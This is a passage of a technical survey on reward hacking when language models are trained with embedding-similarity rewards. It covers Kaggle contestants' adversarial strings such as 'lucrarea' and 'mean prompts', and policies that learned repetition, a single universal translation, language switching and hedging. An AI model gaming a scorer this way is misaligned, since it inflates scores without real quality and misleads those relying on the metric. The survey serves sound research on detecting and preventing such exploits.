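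This shows that GRPO can find high-scoring nonsense without gradients from the scorer. But the code made the nonsense easy to sample, and Zhang and colleagues had switched the KL penalty off. In a normal run, the policy would have to write the gibberish itself. If the starting model gave each token of such a string a probability of 1 in 100,000, a policy that always wrote 100 of these tokens would have a KL divergence of about 1,150 nats. With $\beta=0.04$, the penalty is 46 units of reward, far more than any gain in cosine similarity could offset. With $\beta=0.001$, it is 1.15, which is still more than the similarity can rise if it starts above zero. But if GRPO also divides the rewards by a spread of 0.01, the effective penalty falls to about 0.01, and a small gain in similarity would offset it.

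Sticky tokens incur a much smaller penalty. The first copy of an odd word might add 11.5 nats and the next seven only a few more, because language models assign high probability to continued repetition. If the total is 15 nats, the penalty with $\beta=0.001$ is 0.015 even without the division. The starting model would write all eight copies only about once in three million answers, but the policy might learn to do so gradually, since in Chen and colleagues' plots the similarity moves further with each added copy. Fluent collisions could also incur a small penalty, because each of their words was fairly likely under a language model.

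A learned reward model also differs from a frozen encoder in that its score has no natural maximum, so gibberish can score far above the best real answer. Cosine similarity to a reference is at most 1, which the reference itself scores, so nonsense can at best tie with a perfect copy, although it can still beat a faithful paraphrase. The reference also changes with every prompt, whereas the patterns that fooled the reward model worked on prompts outside the training data. Rewards for novelty or for a raw norm have no reference text to match, so they are more like a learned reward model in this respect.

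## A competition scored by embedding similarity

The odd behaviour of "lucrarea" came to light in LLM Prompt Recovery, a contest on the machine-learning competition site Kaggle that ended in April 2024. The 2,175 teams competed for prize money by trying to raise a similarity score computed with a frozen encoder, and several later described their methods.

### The task and the score

The organisers had Gemma, an open language model from Google, rewrite a set of texts. Contestants received each text before and after rewriting and had to guess the prompt Gemma had followed. The contestant ironbar writes in *Business Understanding* that the hidden test set had about 1,300 items. The organisers released only one worked example, so teams had to make their own training data.

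The score for a guess $y$ was its cosine similarity to the true prompt $y^*$, cubed:

$$R=\cos\big(f(y),f(y^*)\big)^3 .$$

The encoder $f$ was sentence-t5-base. According to the rules, the cube is meant to reduce the "generous score" that embeddings give to wrong answers. Based on Ren and colleagues' measurement of the encoder's mean embedding, two unrelated Wikipedia sentences have an average cosine of about 0.71, or 0.36 after cubing. When ironbar submitted the original texts as guesses, they scored 0.38.

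Anyone could download the encoder and query it without limit. Teams could learn about the hidden prompts only from their leaderboard scores, which they could check up to five times a day.

### Vague guesses

In *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces*, Ömer Yüksel, who finished 11th, scored seven guesses at the prompt "Convert this text into a sea shanty". The last column of the table adds the cube root of each score.

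| Guess | Yüksel's score | Cube root |
|---|---|---|
| Transform this text into a sea shanty. | 0.971 | 0.990 |
| Convert this text into a shanty. | 0.901 | 0.966 |
| Convert this text into a song. | 0.638 | 0.861 |
| Make this text better. | 0.621 | 0.853 |
| Convert this text into song lyrics. | 0.609 | 0.848 |
| Improve this text. | 0.604 | 0.846 |
| Convert this text into rap format. | 0.593 | 0.840 |

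Yüksel doesn't say whether these scores are already cubed, but they almost certainly are. If 0.62 were a plain cosine, "Make this text better" would be less similar to another short rewriting instruction than two random Wikipedia sentences are to each other. The leaderboard, which used cubed scores, also gave 0.60 to the very similar "Improve the text to this".

A guess that identifies the output as a song but misses the word "shanty" scores only 0.017 higher than "Make this text better", and the "song lyrics" version scores lower. But the best strategy also depends on how often a specific guess is right. If a correct guess scores 0.97 and a wrong one scores 0.59, like the rap guess, guessing a specific style beats the vague sentence on average as long as the guess is right more than 7% of the time.

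In practice, wrong guesses were often much further off. ironbar (2024) reports in *Iteration 2. Prompt engineering* that the language model Mixtral scored 0.52 with simple instructions, while submitting "Improve the text to this" for every item scored 0.60. Giving Mixtral worked examples raised its score to 0.61. In *Iteration 7. Pause and analysis* (2024), ironbar suggests two reasons: many different prompts can produce the same rewritten text, so a specific guess scores badly if the true prompt was vague, and the test items may have been harder than the practice data.

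The same notes point out that cubing favours variable guesses rather than penalising them. Guesses with a cosine of 0.75 half the time and 0.95 the other half average 0.64 after cubing, while a steady 0.85 earns 0.61. The vague sentence beat Mixtral's first guesses even though the formula favours variability.

Contestants called a guess of this kind a mean prompt. Yüksel looked for one by computing each candidate's average similarity to a varied pool of prompts. This is a practical way to approach the mean direction, which is algebraically the best hedge. Ironbar's *Iteration 9. Mean prompt optimization* (2024) reports that another contestant published a mean prompt on 4 April that scored 0.63. It began "Please improve this text using the writing style with maintaining the original meaning". The team in 468th place also has 0.63 in CLIST's *Standings LLM Prompt Recovery* (2024), so a contestant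 who copied the published prompt and submitted it for every test item could roughly match a team in the top quarter.

About eight suggestions from GPT-4 failed to improve on that sentence, but a longer search succeeded. *LLM Prompt Recoveryコンペの振り返り* (ktm, 2024), a set of slides looking back on the contest, describes repeatedly swapping, inserting and deleting dictionary words with help from the language model Claude Haiku, and keeping the changes that raised the score on practice data. The resulting instruction was long and stilted, with phrases such as "incorporating a plenteous subject", and scored 0.66.

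### Joining guesses together

Contestants also found that they could put several guesses in one answer. When ironbar appended "Improve the text to this" to Mixtral's guesses, the score rose by 0.02 in each of three comparisons. That gain is within ironbar's estimate of the leaderboard's uncertainty, but other attempts gave similar gains. In ironbar's *Solution Summary*, joining four guesses by the same model raised the score from 0.62 to 0.64, and adding the published mean prompt to the joined guesses of four models raised the final score from 0.65 to 0.67. *LLM Prompt Recovery 银牌方案总结(1)* (Roschild.Rui, 2024) describes a silver-medal entry that joined the guesses of three models. The models scored 0.64 to 0.65 separately, and the entry also finished with 0.67.

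A likely cause is that sentence-t5-base averages its token vectors. payanotty (2024), in *LLM_Prompt_Recovery*, suggests that joining texts has roughly the effect of averaging their embeddings, but calls this a guess. The algebra shows how such averaging could help. If two guesses each have a cosine of $c$ with the true prompt and a cosine of $s$ with each other, their average has a cosine with the true prompt of

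$$c\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s}} .$$

With $c=0.86$ and $s=0.90$, this is 0.88, and the cubed score rises from 0.64 to 0.69. The guesses err in different directions, so averaging them cancels part of the errors. The contestants' gains were smaller, which may be because their guesses were more alike or because the encoder only approximately averages them.

Joining several models' guesses adds some information about the item, so part of that gain may be a real improvement. A fixed sentence adds no such information and raises the score by moving the answer towards what the hidden prompts have in common.

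The seventh-placed contestant made this compromise explicit. As *成為特級LLM咒言師的第一天* (2024), an article in a Chinese-language series on the contest, explains, two language models guessed the prompt, and the contestant computed their agreement $a$, the cubed cosine between their guesses. The program then aimed for a weighted average of embeddings, giving the two guesses a combined weight of

$$w=0.2+0.4a^2$$

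and the mean prompt the rest. If the models agreed completely, their guesses got 60% of the weight, but at an agreement of 0.5 they got only 30%. To turn this target back into text, the program started with the mean prompt joined to one of the guesses, then made random changes to tokens and kept those that brought the embedding closer. The mean prompt itself had come from a similar process, with the leaderboard as judge, and contained fragments such as "articleify" and "PubliORE".

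### Searching for nonsense

Yüksel's search was more systematic. It filled ten positions from left to right, trying every ordinary token in the encoder's vocabulary at each position and keeping the one that gave the highest average similarity to his pool of prompts. It then repeated the process. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the two passes tried about 640,000 candidate strings. The search needed only the encoder's scores, not its gradients. It produced "Text this PieceICWLISHTION aslucrarea", which Yüksel reports scores higher on average than any natural-language prompt. More elaborate searches improved on it, but with diminishing returns.

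*Prompt Recovery Challenge*, the write-up of the team that finished 13th, reports that the team's best entry gave the same string for every item. The team found the string with a genetic algorithm, a search that makes many random variations of the best strings so far and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The search used only whole, common words, and its strings grew to 50 or 60 words before the team added a step to prune them. The final score was only about half a percentage point below the public one, so the string also worked on hidden prompts that had not counted toward the public score.

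The team also divided its practice prompts into 13 clusters and searched for a separate string for each. These strings scored 1% to 8% better than the general one on prompts inside their cluster and 1% to 8% worse on prompts outside it. But the team could identify the right cluster only 40% of the time, and estimated that it needed 60% accuracy for a meaningful gain. A policy trained on prompts with obvious topics would choose the right string more easily.

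### "Lucrarea" and the end-of-text marker

The winning team appended a string to its guesses, made up of a few English words followed by repeated copies of "lucrarea". According to the winners, as quoted by payanotty, this raised the score by up to 0.05. ktm reports that the entries in the first five places and in tenth place all appended the word. Keyu He writes in *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition* that his team scored 0.657, which was 0.059 below first place, so the winners scored about 0.716. The next two teams scored 0.71.

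ktm tried to predict features of the hidden prompts from the texts. Predicting the requested tone raised the score by 0.01, predicting topic words by 0.01 to 0.02, and recognising the type of document by as little as 0.003. The winning string carried no information about the item, but its largest gain was bigger than any of these.

"Lucrarea" is Romanian for "work", but its meaning is probably unrelated to the effect. The T5 tokenizer adds an end-of-text marker to every input. According to payanotty, extra copies of this marker raise similarities in the PyTorch version of the encoder. The organisers used the TensorFlow version, which treats a typed marker as ordinary characters, so the winners searched for ordinary text with an embedding close to the marker's. ktm gives a slightly different explanation, that "lucrarea" is close to the pieces into which TensorFlow splits the marker, and says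 that why they are close is unknown.

Extra copies of something like the marker may help because every hidden prompt's embedding includes the marker. For a ten-token prompt, the embedding is the average of eleven vectors, one of which is the marker's. Adding copies to a guess would strengthen a component that the guess shares with every possible reference.

The pull towards 0.8 that Chen and colleagues measured on Wikipedia sentences doesn't fully explain the contest result. A score of 0.66 already corresponds to a cosine of about 0.87, so a pull towards 0.8 should have lowered the score. The hidden prompts were short and all concerned rewriting, so the word may have pulled their similarities towards a higher value. The English words in the winning string may also have contributed.

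### What would carry over to a policy

These contestants and a policy in training face the same kind of scorer, a frozen encoder with hidden reference texts. The contest shows that people who deliberately optimise such a score can find both the mean direction and odd tokens, and that the resulting text can score well against references they have never seen. But none of these contestants describes using reinforcement learning to train a model on the score. People worked out the tricks, shared them on a forum and even accounted for the organisers' software version.

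The competition also did not penalize improbable text. By the earlier estimate for sticky tokens, a KL penalty with $\beta=0.04$ would subtract 0.6 from a policy's reward for eight copies, twelve times the winners' largest gain. With $\beta=0.001$, the trick would still raise the total reward. A sentence such as "Make this text better" would incur a much smaller penalty and is easy to sample, so a policy is more likely to learn the mean prompt than the sticky-token trick.

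The setting was also unusually favourable to mean prompts, because the encoder is strongly anisotropic and the hidden prompts were all requests for the same kind of thing. One fixed answer could score much lower with another encoder or more varied hidden prompts.

### Requiring valid English

Yüksel suggests combining the similarity score with a classifier that detects valid English sentences. This would block his greedy string and the run of "lucrarea", and probably most of the other gibberish. He acknowledges that contestants could still look for grammatical text that scores too highly, or for nonsense that gets past the classifier. A policy could do the same in training, because the classifier would be another frozen scorer.

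In the contest, the check would probably accept "Make this text better" and a series of separate guesses, each in its own sentence, because both are good English. A lenient classifier might also accept ktm's stilted instruction, which scored 0.66 without any nonsense words, so the check might remove only the last 0.05 or so of the winners' 0.716. A strict classifier would reject more, including the clumsy published mean prompt, but it might also reject hurried or ungrammatical prompts that a real user could have written.

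In *Solution Summary*, ironbar suggests replacing similarity with perplexity, which would take more compute. This presumably means measuring the probability Gemma assigns to the rewritten text, given the original text and the guessed prompt. Any prompt that would plausibly produce the sea shanty could then score well, whatever its wording, while "Make this text better" would score badly because it makes a sea shanty very unlikely.

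## Training runs rewarded for similarity to a reference text

Unlike the Kaggle contestants, who knew how their scorer worked and looked for its weaknesses, a policy in training only samples outputs and gets scores back. Several teams have trained translation systems and language models with rewards for similarity to a reference text. In some of their runs the reward rose while quality did not, and the shape of the embedding space explains only some of these failures.

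### Repetition in translation

Wieting and colleagues tuned systems that translate Czech, German, Russian and Turkish into English. Their encoder stores a 300-number vector for each subword (a word or a piece of one) and embeds a sentence by averaging the vectors of its subwords. The reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the system's translation and a human translation.

They used minimum risk training, which predates GRPO. For each source sentence $x$, the system lists a set $U$ of eight highly probable translations, and training reduces their expected cost,

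$$\sum_{u\in U}\big(1-R(u)\big)\,\frac{p(u\mid x)}{\sum_{u'\in U}p(u'\mid x)} .$$

This shifts probability towards the candidates with higher rewards. Unlike GRPO, the formula doesn't divide the rewards by their spread, so it doesn't magnify small differences between nearly tied rewards.

In Wieting and colleagues' early experiments, where similarity was the only reward, the systems learned to write long sentences, often with repeated words. Repeating a whole text leaves its embedding from this encoder unchanged, so the reward didn't discourage repetition. That doesn't explain why the systems started repeating words. They may have earned more reward by changing how often each word appeared, but the researchers didn't test this.

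Their first repair, a penalty on translations longer than the reference, favoured short sentences. The final version penalises any difference in length. With $|r|$ and $|h|$ as the lengths of the reference and the output, the reward, called SIMILE, is

$$\text{SIMILE}=\text{LP}^{\,0.25}\cos\big(f(h),f(r)\big),\qquad \text{LP}=e^{\,1-\frac{\max(|r|,|h|)}{\min(|r|,|h|)}} .$$

A translation 10% longer than the reference keeps 97.5% of its similarity score, and one twice as long keeps 78%. The training objective also included the usual likelihood loss, with a weight of 0.2 to 0.4, which favours reproducing the human translation word for word.

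For comparison, Wieting and colleagues trained the same systems on BLEU, a standard score that counts the words and short phrases an output shares with the reference. Human raters then judged 200 sentences per language on a scale from 0 to 5. The table shows how much similarity and BLEU, both on a scale of 0 to 100, changed after SIMILE training, along with the average human ratings.

| Source language | Similarity | BLEU | Rating, untuned | Rating, BLEU reward | Rating, SIMILE reward |
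|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | +1.3 | +0.6 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| German | +1.3 | +1.0 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Russian | +1.6 | +0.5 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | +1.8 | +1.0 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

Training on SIMILE raised BLEU more than training on BLEU did in all four languages, and human ratings also rose in three of them. Turkish had the largest gain in similarity, but its human rating fell by 0.20, more than the rating rose in any other language. The Turkish system also repeated itself much more than the untuned and BLEU-trained systems did. This is a clear case of exploitation, and it didn't show up in the BLEU scores even though BLEU doesn't use SIMILE's encoder.

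The length penalty has little effect on repetition that replaces other words. For the reference "We are talking about the 21st century: servants", the tuned Turkish system produced "In the 21st century, the 21st century is servants". This output is one word longer than the reference, so the penalty lowers its score by about 3%. The untuned system had produced the same sentence, so training preserved an existing error. Turkish also had the lowest BLEU before tuning, and Wieting and colleagues suspect that training with SIMILE requires a system that already translates reasonably well.

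The Turkish system translated "Prof. Dr. Caglar continued:" as "There are no Dr. Caglar", keeping the name but losing the rest. Across the four languages, SIMILE training beat BLEU training by about 1.5 points on numbers and 2.5 points on symbols, but made almost no difference for words like "the". This fits the fact that informative words tend to have longer vectors, though nobody tested this explanation by retraining a system with vectors of equal length.

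### Penalties for length and repetition

Other similarity rewards have led to long outputs without any averaging of vectors. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions a person shows, and scored its words against a reference list. The score ignored synonyms, so extra words cost nothing and might match, and the model learned to write long lists of emotions. The project tried three penalties. For an output of $n$ words and a shorter reference of $m$ words, they multiply the reward by

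$$\frac{1}{n-m+1},\qquad \frac{m}{n}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{\log m}{\log n}.$$

For an eight-word output and a four-word reference, these factors are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.67, all stricter than SIMILE's 0.78. If the reference is a single word, the logarithmic factor is zero for any longer output. None of the three penalises an output for being shorter than the reference.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques of answers, and a second language model judged how similar they were to human critiques. When the reward counted only how many of the human points were covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. Balancing coverage with precision worked for a while, but later in training the model began repeating the same critique. Its similarity reward rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell. The fix was to instruct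 the judge to check for repeated arguments first. Because this repetition arose with a language model as the judge, not an embedding model, repetition in an output is weak evidence that an encoder's pooling is at fault.

*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) gives partial credit to an agent's failed attempts by comparing each step with the steps of a successful attempt. Raw similarity would reward an agent for repeating an action, because each repeat resembles some step of the reference. The method therefore credits a step only if it is similar enough to a reference step that comes after all those already matched, so repeating an action earns no further credit. The scorer is a frozen cross-encoder, a model that processes both texts together, but the same rule would work with embeddings if a designer split long answers into sentences.

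### One sentence for every reference

*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses minimum risk training to compare six translation metrics as rewards, including BERTScore and BLEURT. BLEURT is a contrast case because it takes the output and reference together as input and predicts the rating a human would give, after being trained on rated translations. It doesn't embed the output separately, and the reference itself need not get the highest possible score.

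Training on BLEURT raised the score for English-to-German translation by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The system had learned to write a clumsy German hotel review praising the location and staff. It gave this review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a version differing by one capital letter for another 386. The review scored 0.87 on BLEURT against the reference "123" and 0.90 against "a". The translation data contained many hotel reviews, so the system could produce such a sentence easily. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT scored it highly because its own training data came from similar sources.

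Under a cosine reward, a single text's average score against the references is highest when its embedding points in the mean direction of the reference embeddings. If the encoder spreads its embeddings widely, that maximum is low, and the reward couldn't fail this badly. Encoders such as E5-large crowd their embeddings together, which makes the maximum high enough for one sentence to score well against every reference.

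The BERTScore runs stayed stable, but they tested that stability only weakly. The table shows how far each reward had risen at its peak and how BLEU had changed by then.

| Reward | Direction | Rise in reward | Steps to peak | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | English to Chinese | 29.0% | 3,500 | −97% |
| BLEURT | English to German | 15.0% | 5,750 | −100% |
| BLEURT | English to Finnish | 2.2% | 1,400 | −51% |
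| BLEURT | Chinese to English | 1.7% | 550 | −7% |
| BERTScore | English to Chinese | 0.9% | 250 | +0.3% |
| BERTScore | English to German | 0.7% | 100 | +0.7% |

Training with BLEURT as the reward severely damaged translations only in the runs where the BLEURT score kept rising for a thousand steps or more. BERTScore rose by less than 1% in all six translation directions and peaked within 300 steps. It may be harder to exploit, since precision and recall both have to stay high. But the twelve candidates for each sentence came from beam search, which lists highly probable translations, so the system may never have produced a translation that BERTScore overrates.

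### Likelihood terms and combined rewards

Yan and colleagues found two repairs for BLEURT. One mixes the usual likelihood loss into the objective:

$$\mathcal L=\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{risk}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{likelihood}} .$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore held steady while the trained metrics improved. The likelihood term works somewhat like a KL penalty, because a hotel review is a very improbable translation of most source sentences. Stopping the plain BLEURT run before it collapsed gave larger gains on the trained metrics but lowered BLEU and BERTScore.

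The other fix adds a second metric to the reward. Yan and colleagues measured variety by the entropy of the output sentences, which is highest when no two are the same. Training on BLEURT alone gave 6.58 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 96 equally common sentences. Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET, which is a trained metric like BLEURT, gave 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences and the same as the human translations.

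These results show that the single repeated sentence was gone, but they are weaker evidence of better translation. Yan and colleagues used no human raters, and metrics built on the same pretrained network tend to rise and fall together. BERTScore and BLEURT both use BERT, for example, so they may share errors that combining them wouldn't correct.

A combined reward can also cover a known weakness of embeddings, which is that a negation may barely change the cosine similarity. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* checks facts with a model that tests whether the output and the reference imply or contradict each other, which could catch such a negation. The cut-off for the combined score starts low and rises during training, so early attempts can still pass.

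*Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026), another project on recognising emotions, instead converts the cosine into three reward levels. Using the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, it gives a reward of 1 for a cosine of at least 0.7, 0.5 for one between 0.5 and 0.7, and 0 for anything lower. The stated purpose is to stabilise training. Under GRPO, the levels would also stop a policy from gaining an advantage through tiny differences within a band, and a policy could not increase its reward by exploiting the encoder's quirks above 0.7. The scheme is weakest at the boundaries, where a rise from 0.699 to 0.701 adds 0.5 to the reward, as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.7.

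### BERTScore as a reward for language models

BERTScore did worse with language models that write long answers. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* used GRPO to train chat models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on questions from a Reddit forum and two sets of instructions. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5.

| Training | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
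| None | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| GRPO on BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| GRPO on ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| GRPO on PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| Imitating the references | 2.57 | 2.59 |

PrefBERT is the paper's own scorer. Like BLEURT, it reads the reference and the answer together and predicts a human rating, so its success doesn't show that a plain embedding reward is safe.

The 3B model's BERTScore reward rose by 0.25 during training. The paper calls this change minimal, but it is far larger than the one Yan and colleagues saw in translation. GPT-4's rating fell slightly, and human raters gave the trained model 3.23 and the untrained one 3.21. When reward rises but quality stays flat, the model is exploiting the reward in the broad sense. The answers tended to be generic. For example, when asked to sort three AI technologies into categories, the model defined each one instead.

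A policy aiming for the mean direction would write generic answers, but there are two other possible explanations for them. The paper suggests that the signal was too weak to teach anything specific. Poor references may also be the cause. On the Reddit questions, GPT-4's rating of the 1.5B model fell from 3.61 to 2.34 when BERTScore was the reward, and imitating the same references lowered it to 2.18. The paper notes that many of the Reddit answers are casual or wrong. A policy that moves closer to poor references gets worse without exploiting any flaw in the encoder.

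*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains a model to reconstruct a text from a language model's internal activations. For each text, the researchers picked the candidates with the highest and lowest BERTScore and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. After about 18,000 such pairs, BERTScore had hardly moved, and the reconstructions preserved slightly less of the gist and the details. Training on a language model's judgements instead improved both, while BERTScore fell. The candidates were fixed in advance, so the model couldn't find new exploits during training. The problem was that a higher BERTScore often didn't mean a better reconstruction. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses BERTScore with the same encoder, DeBERTa-XLarge-MNLI, as a reward in reinforcement learning, so it may face the same problem.

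### Exam explanations

Pappone and colleagues got the most favourable result for an embedding reward, in training a model to write Italian exam explanations. They started from an 8-billion-parameter model they had already trained on textbooks and worked explanations. To compute the similarity reward, they took the cosine similarity between Qwen3-0.6B embeddings, subtracted a baseline and multiplied the result by four. They also rewarded the right answer, the right format and a non-empty reasoning section, and each of these three rewards had a maximum of 1. They trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using six answers per prompt and a KL weight of 0.05.

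Pappone and colleagues then replaced the similarity reward with other rewards and had three language models compare the explanations in pairs. They converted the results to Elo ratings.

| Reward for the explanation | Elo |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 1554 |
| Embedding similarity plus ROUGE | 1542 |
| ROUGE | 1507 |
| Language model as judge | 1481 |
| Starting model, no further training | 1467 |

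A 47-point lead over ROUGE means winning about 57% of comparisons. The 12-point lead over the combined reward means winning about 52%, which could easily be chance. Models trained with each of the three main rewards had the same accuracy on a set of reasoning questions, about 0.58, compared with 0.47 for the starting model. The embedding reward therefore seems to have improved the model's explanations more than its accuracy.

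The team reported no exploit, though they acknowledge that the policy could still game the reward in unforeseen ways. The reward was never negative in practice, which is evidence against the crudest form of blandness, because a text at the average embedding would get a negative score. The policy could still have overshot the reference. The team also did no run with plain cosine similarity, so it is unclear whether the subtraction helped.

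The judges are another reason for caution, because a language model used as a judge can give high ratings to an exploit that people rate poorly. In the PrefBERT experiments, the 3B policy trained with a larger reward model reached its limit of 1,024 tokens within 60 steps. GPT-4 rated its long answers 3.99, the highest of any trained model, but human raters gave them 2.55.

### Leaving the target language

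The Tibetan project of Zhang and colleagues shows a different failure. They started from Qwen3-4B, gave it 5,000 supervised examples so that it could write some Tibetan, and then ran GRPO once through about 90,000 sentence pairs for translation and 15,000 articles for headlines. The frozen encoder was a multilingual model with extra Tibetan training, which they had tuned on pairs of Chinese and Tibetan sentences. The reward was

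$$R=1.5\,R_{\text{sim}}+1.0\,R_{\text{lang}},$$

where $R_{\text{sim}}$ is the cosine after the threshold and rescaling, and $R_{\text{lang}}$ is 1 if a simple check of the characters finds a single language and 0 if it finds a mixture. A mixed answer can still outscore a consistent one, but only if its rescaled similarity is higher by more than 0.67.

GRPO raised the average similarity of the translations from 0.56 to 0.72 and their BLEU from 0.40 to 0.45. This was still far below the maximum of its own reward, since a model trained to imitate all the reference translations reached a similarity of 0.83 with the same encoder. The imitation model also had a BLEU of 0.60, and GPT-5.2 preferred its translations 59% of the time and GRPO's 34%. For headlines, the two methods had almost equal similarity, and GPT-5.2 preferred GRPO's 51% of the time and the imitation model's 35%. GRPO's translation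 model also kept more of its general ability in Chinese.

An ablation varied the parts of the reward for translation:

| Reward | Similarity after training |
|---|---|
| Embedding and language check | 0.72 |
| BLEU and language check | 0.64 |
| BLEU, embedding and language check | 0.62 |
| BLEU and embedding | 0.23 |

Removing the language check from the three-part reward lowered the similarity from 0.62 to 0.23, and the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. The result looks more like collapse than exploitation, because 0.23 is far below the starting model's 0.56, whereas the team had feared that mixed-language outputs would score well. The reward also included BLEU, and the ablation has no run trained on similarity alone, so it doesn't show how a model would behave if rewarded only for similarity.

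The threshold may explain why the policy didn't recover. Zhang and colleagues set it near the similarity level the model had reached before GRPO, and any similarity below it earns zero. Once most outputs had fallen well below the threshold, small improvements in similarity would have earned nothing from the embedding term. This is a guess based on the formula, and a run with an unthresholded cosine would test it.

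In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of exploitation through language switching. They trained models to translate English into Japanese or Chinese, rewarding the sum of BLEURT and a readability score. The readability scorers didn't check the language, and Llama-3.2-3B learned to leave the text in simple English. For Chinese, the share of outputs not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. For Japanese, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time.

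The cause lies in how GRPO adds up rewards. It sums them first and then divides by the standard deviation of the total, so the reward that varies most has the most influence. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}} .$$

Readability scores varied more than BLEURT scores, so the policy followed readability. Embedding similarities usually vary little too, so they would also have less influence on the policy. Suppose half the answers in a group are correct, so that the correctness reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, while similarity has a standard deviation of 0.1. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.98 with correctness and 0.20 with similarity. When every answer in the group is correct, similarity alone determines the advantage. In a run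 like that of Pappone and colleagues, the encoder's influence would therefore depend on how much the answers differ in the other qualities being rewarded.

Ichihara and colleagues divide each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, so two uncorrelated rewards each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. This cut the non-Chinese outputs to 5.6%. Under ordinary GRPO, a large penalty for text that a language detector didn't recognise as Chinese cut them to 1.2%, and combining the two methods cut them to 0.6%. Unlike the language check, separate scaling of an embedding reward magnifies the encoder's small errors whenever the similarities in a group are nearly equal.

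### Generic and hedged answers

No other project has directly tested whether policies learn to aim for the average of the possible references, but similar behaviour appeared in two of them. Plashchinsky rewarded versions of GPT-2, a small, old language model, for similarity to answers from a GPT-4-class model. In one task, the model had to turn a positive sentence into a related negative one. The reward quickly jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there, while the policy's randomness fell almost to zero. Plashchinsky takes this to mean that the model found a family of high-scoring negative rewrites and kept using them.

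That would be a learned mean prompt if the rewrites didn't depend on what the original sentence was about. But a model that had found one correct way to do the task would also become less random. The paper tracks only the reward, the randomness and the change between successive policies, so we can't tell which happened. The copying task would have been easy to check by comparing each output with the text, but there too the paper shows only that the reward reached 0.6 to 0.8.

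*CoRe* (2026) documents hedging in more detail. It trained a language model to rewrite search queries for a video service, and a relevance model scored how well each new query matched videos that users had clicked. The policy learned to append clauses that named several things the user might have meant. The relevance model's scores were slightly biased toward shared words, so covering more intentions raised the score for clicked videos and hardly changed it for the others. The model also processed only the beginning of each query, so text after the cut-off didn't affect the score. Although this scorer was a trained relevance model, an embedding model with a limited input length would also leave out the end of a long answer.

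Generic output becomes more rewarding when even irrelevant text gets a high similarity score. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) rewards a language model for writing continuations that resemble the real one, measured by the cosine between hidden states. In an example about a convergent integral, a good continuation scores 0.76, while the irrelevant "shall not be less than" scores 0.51. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a high minimum score shared by all answers has no effect unless some answers can score above it without becoming relevant.

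If the policy can learn the reference texts, it can also score well by copying them. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a system that writes social-media posts. Its reward multiplies the new post's similarity to each past post by that past post's success and takes the largest product. A copy of the most successful post therefore scores highest under this formula, whatever the new post was supposed to be about. This conclusion follows from the formula alone, and a separate reward or a check for duplicates could prevent the copying.

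### How hard the runs pushed

The runs with a similarity reward differ in how much opportunity they gave the policy to exploit it.

| Run | Starting model | Training | Limit on drift | Quality check outside the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wieting and colleagues | translation systems | 10 passes over 208,000–284,000 pairs, then a slow-down phase | likelihood loss | BLEU, human ratings |
| Yan and colleagues, BERTScore | translation systems | peak after 50–300 steps | none | five other metrics |
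| *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, BERTScore | 1.5B and 3B chat models | one pass over about 29,500 prompts | KL penalty | GPT-4, human ratings for 3B |
| Pappone and colleagues | 8B model trained for the task | 1,000 steps | KL penalty, weight 0.05 | three language models, answer accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues, translation | 4B model after 5,000 examples | one pass over about 90,000 pairs | KL weight not stated | BLEU, GPT-5.2 |
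| Plashchinsky | GPT-2, 124M and 774M | 100,000 outputs | weight 0.00005, relative to the previous policy | none |

Only two of these projects used human raters, and both found a case where the reward rose without a matching gain in quality. The others may not have had this problem, or their automatic judges may have missed it. Plashchinsky's penalty was the weakest by far. It also measured change from the previous policy, so the model could drift any distance in small steps.

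Weak starting models seem to have fared worst. Turkish had the lowest BLEU before tuning and was the only language to lose quality under SIMILE, although human raters had scored the untuned German system slightly lower than the Turkish one. Training on BERTScore lowered the 1.5B model's rating by 0.74 and the 3B model's by 0.10. In the translation runs on BLEURT and readability, Llama started as a worse translator than Qwen and switched language more readily. A weak model samples more repetition, vagueness and wrong-language text from the start, and a reward that scores these flaws well or fails to penalise them can make them common. These comparisons can't separate model size from skill, because the two vary together.

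A designer who suspects that a policy is hedging can score its outputs against the references for other prompts. Real improvement should raise similarity to the prompt's own reference much more than to the others, while a policy moving towards the mean direction would raise both. The test uses only embeddings the training run has already computed, and it would have helped explain the generic answers under BERTScore and the fixed rewrites in Plashchinsky's experiment.

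## Training runs rewarded for matching text to images

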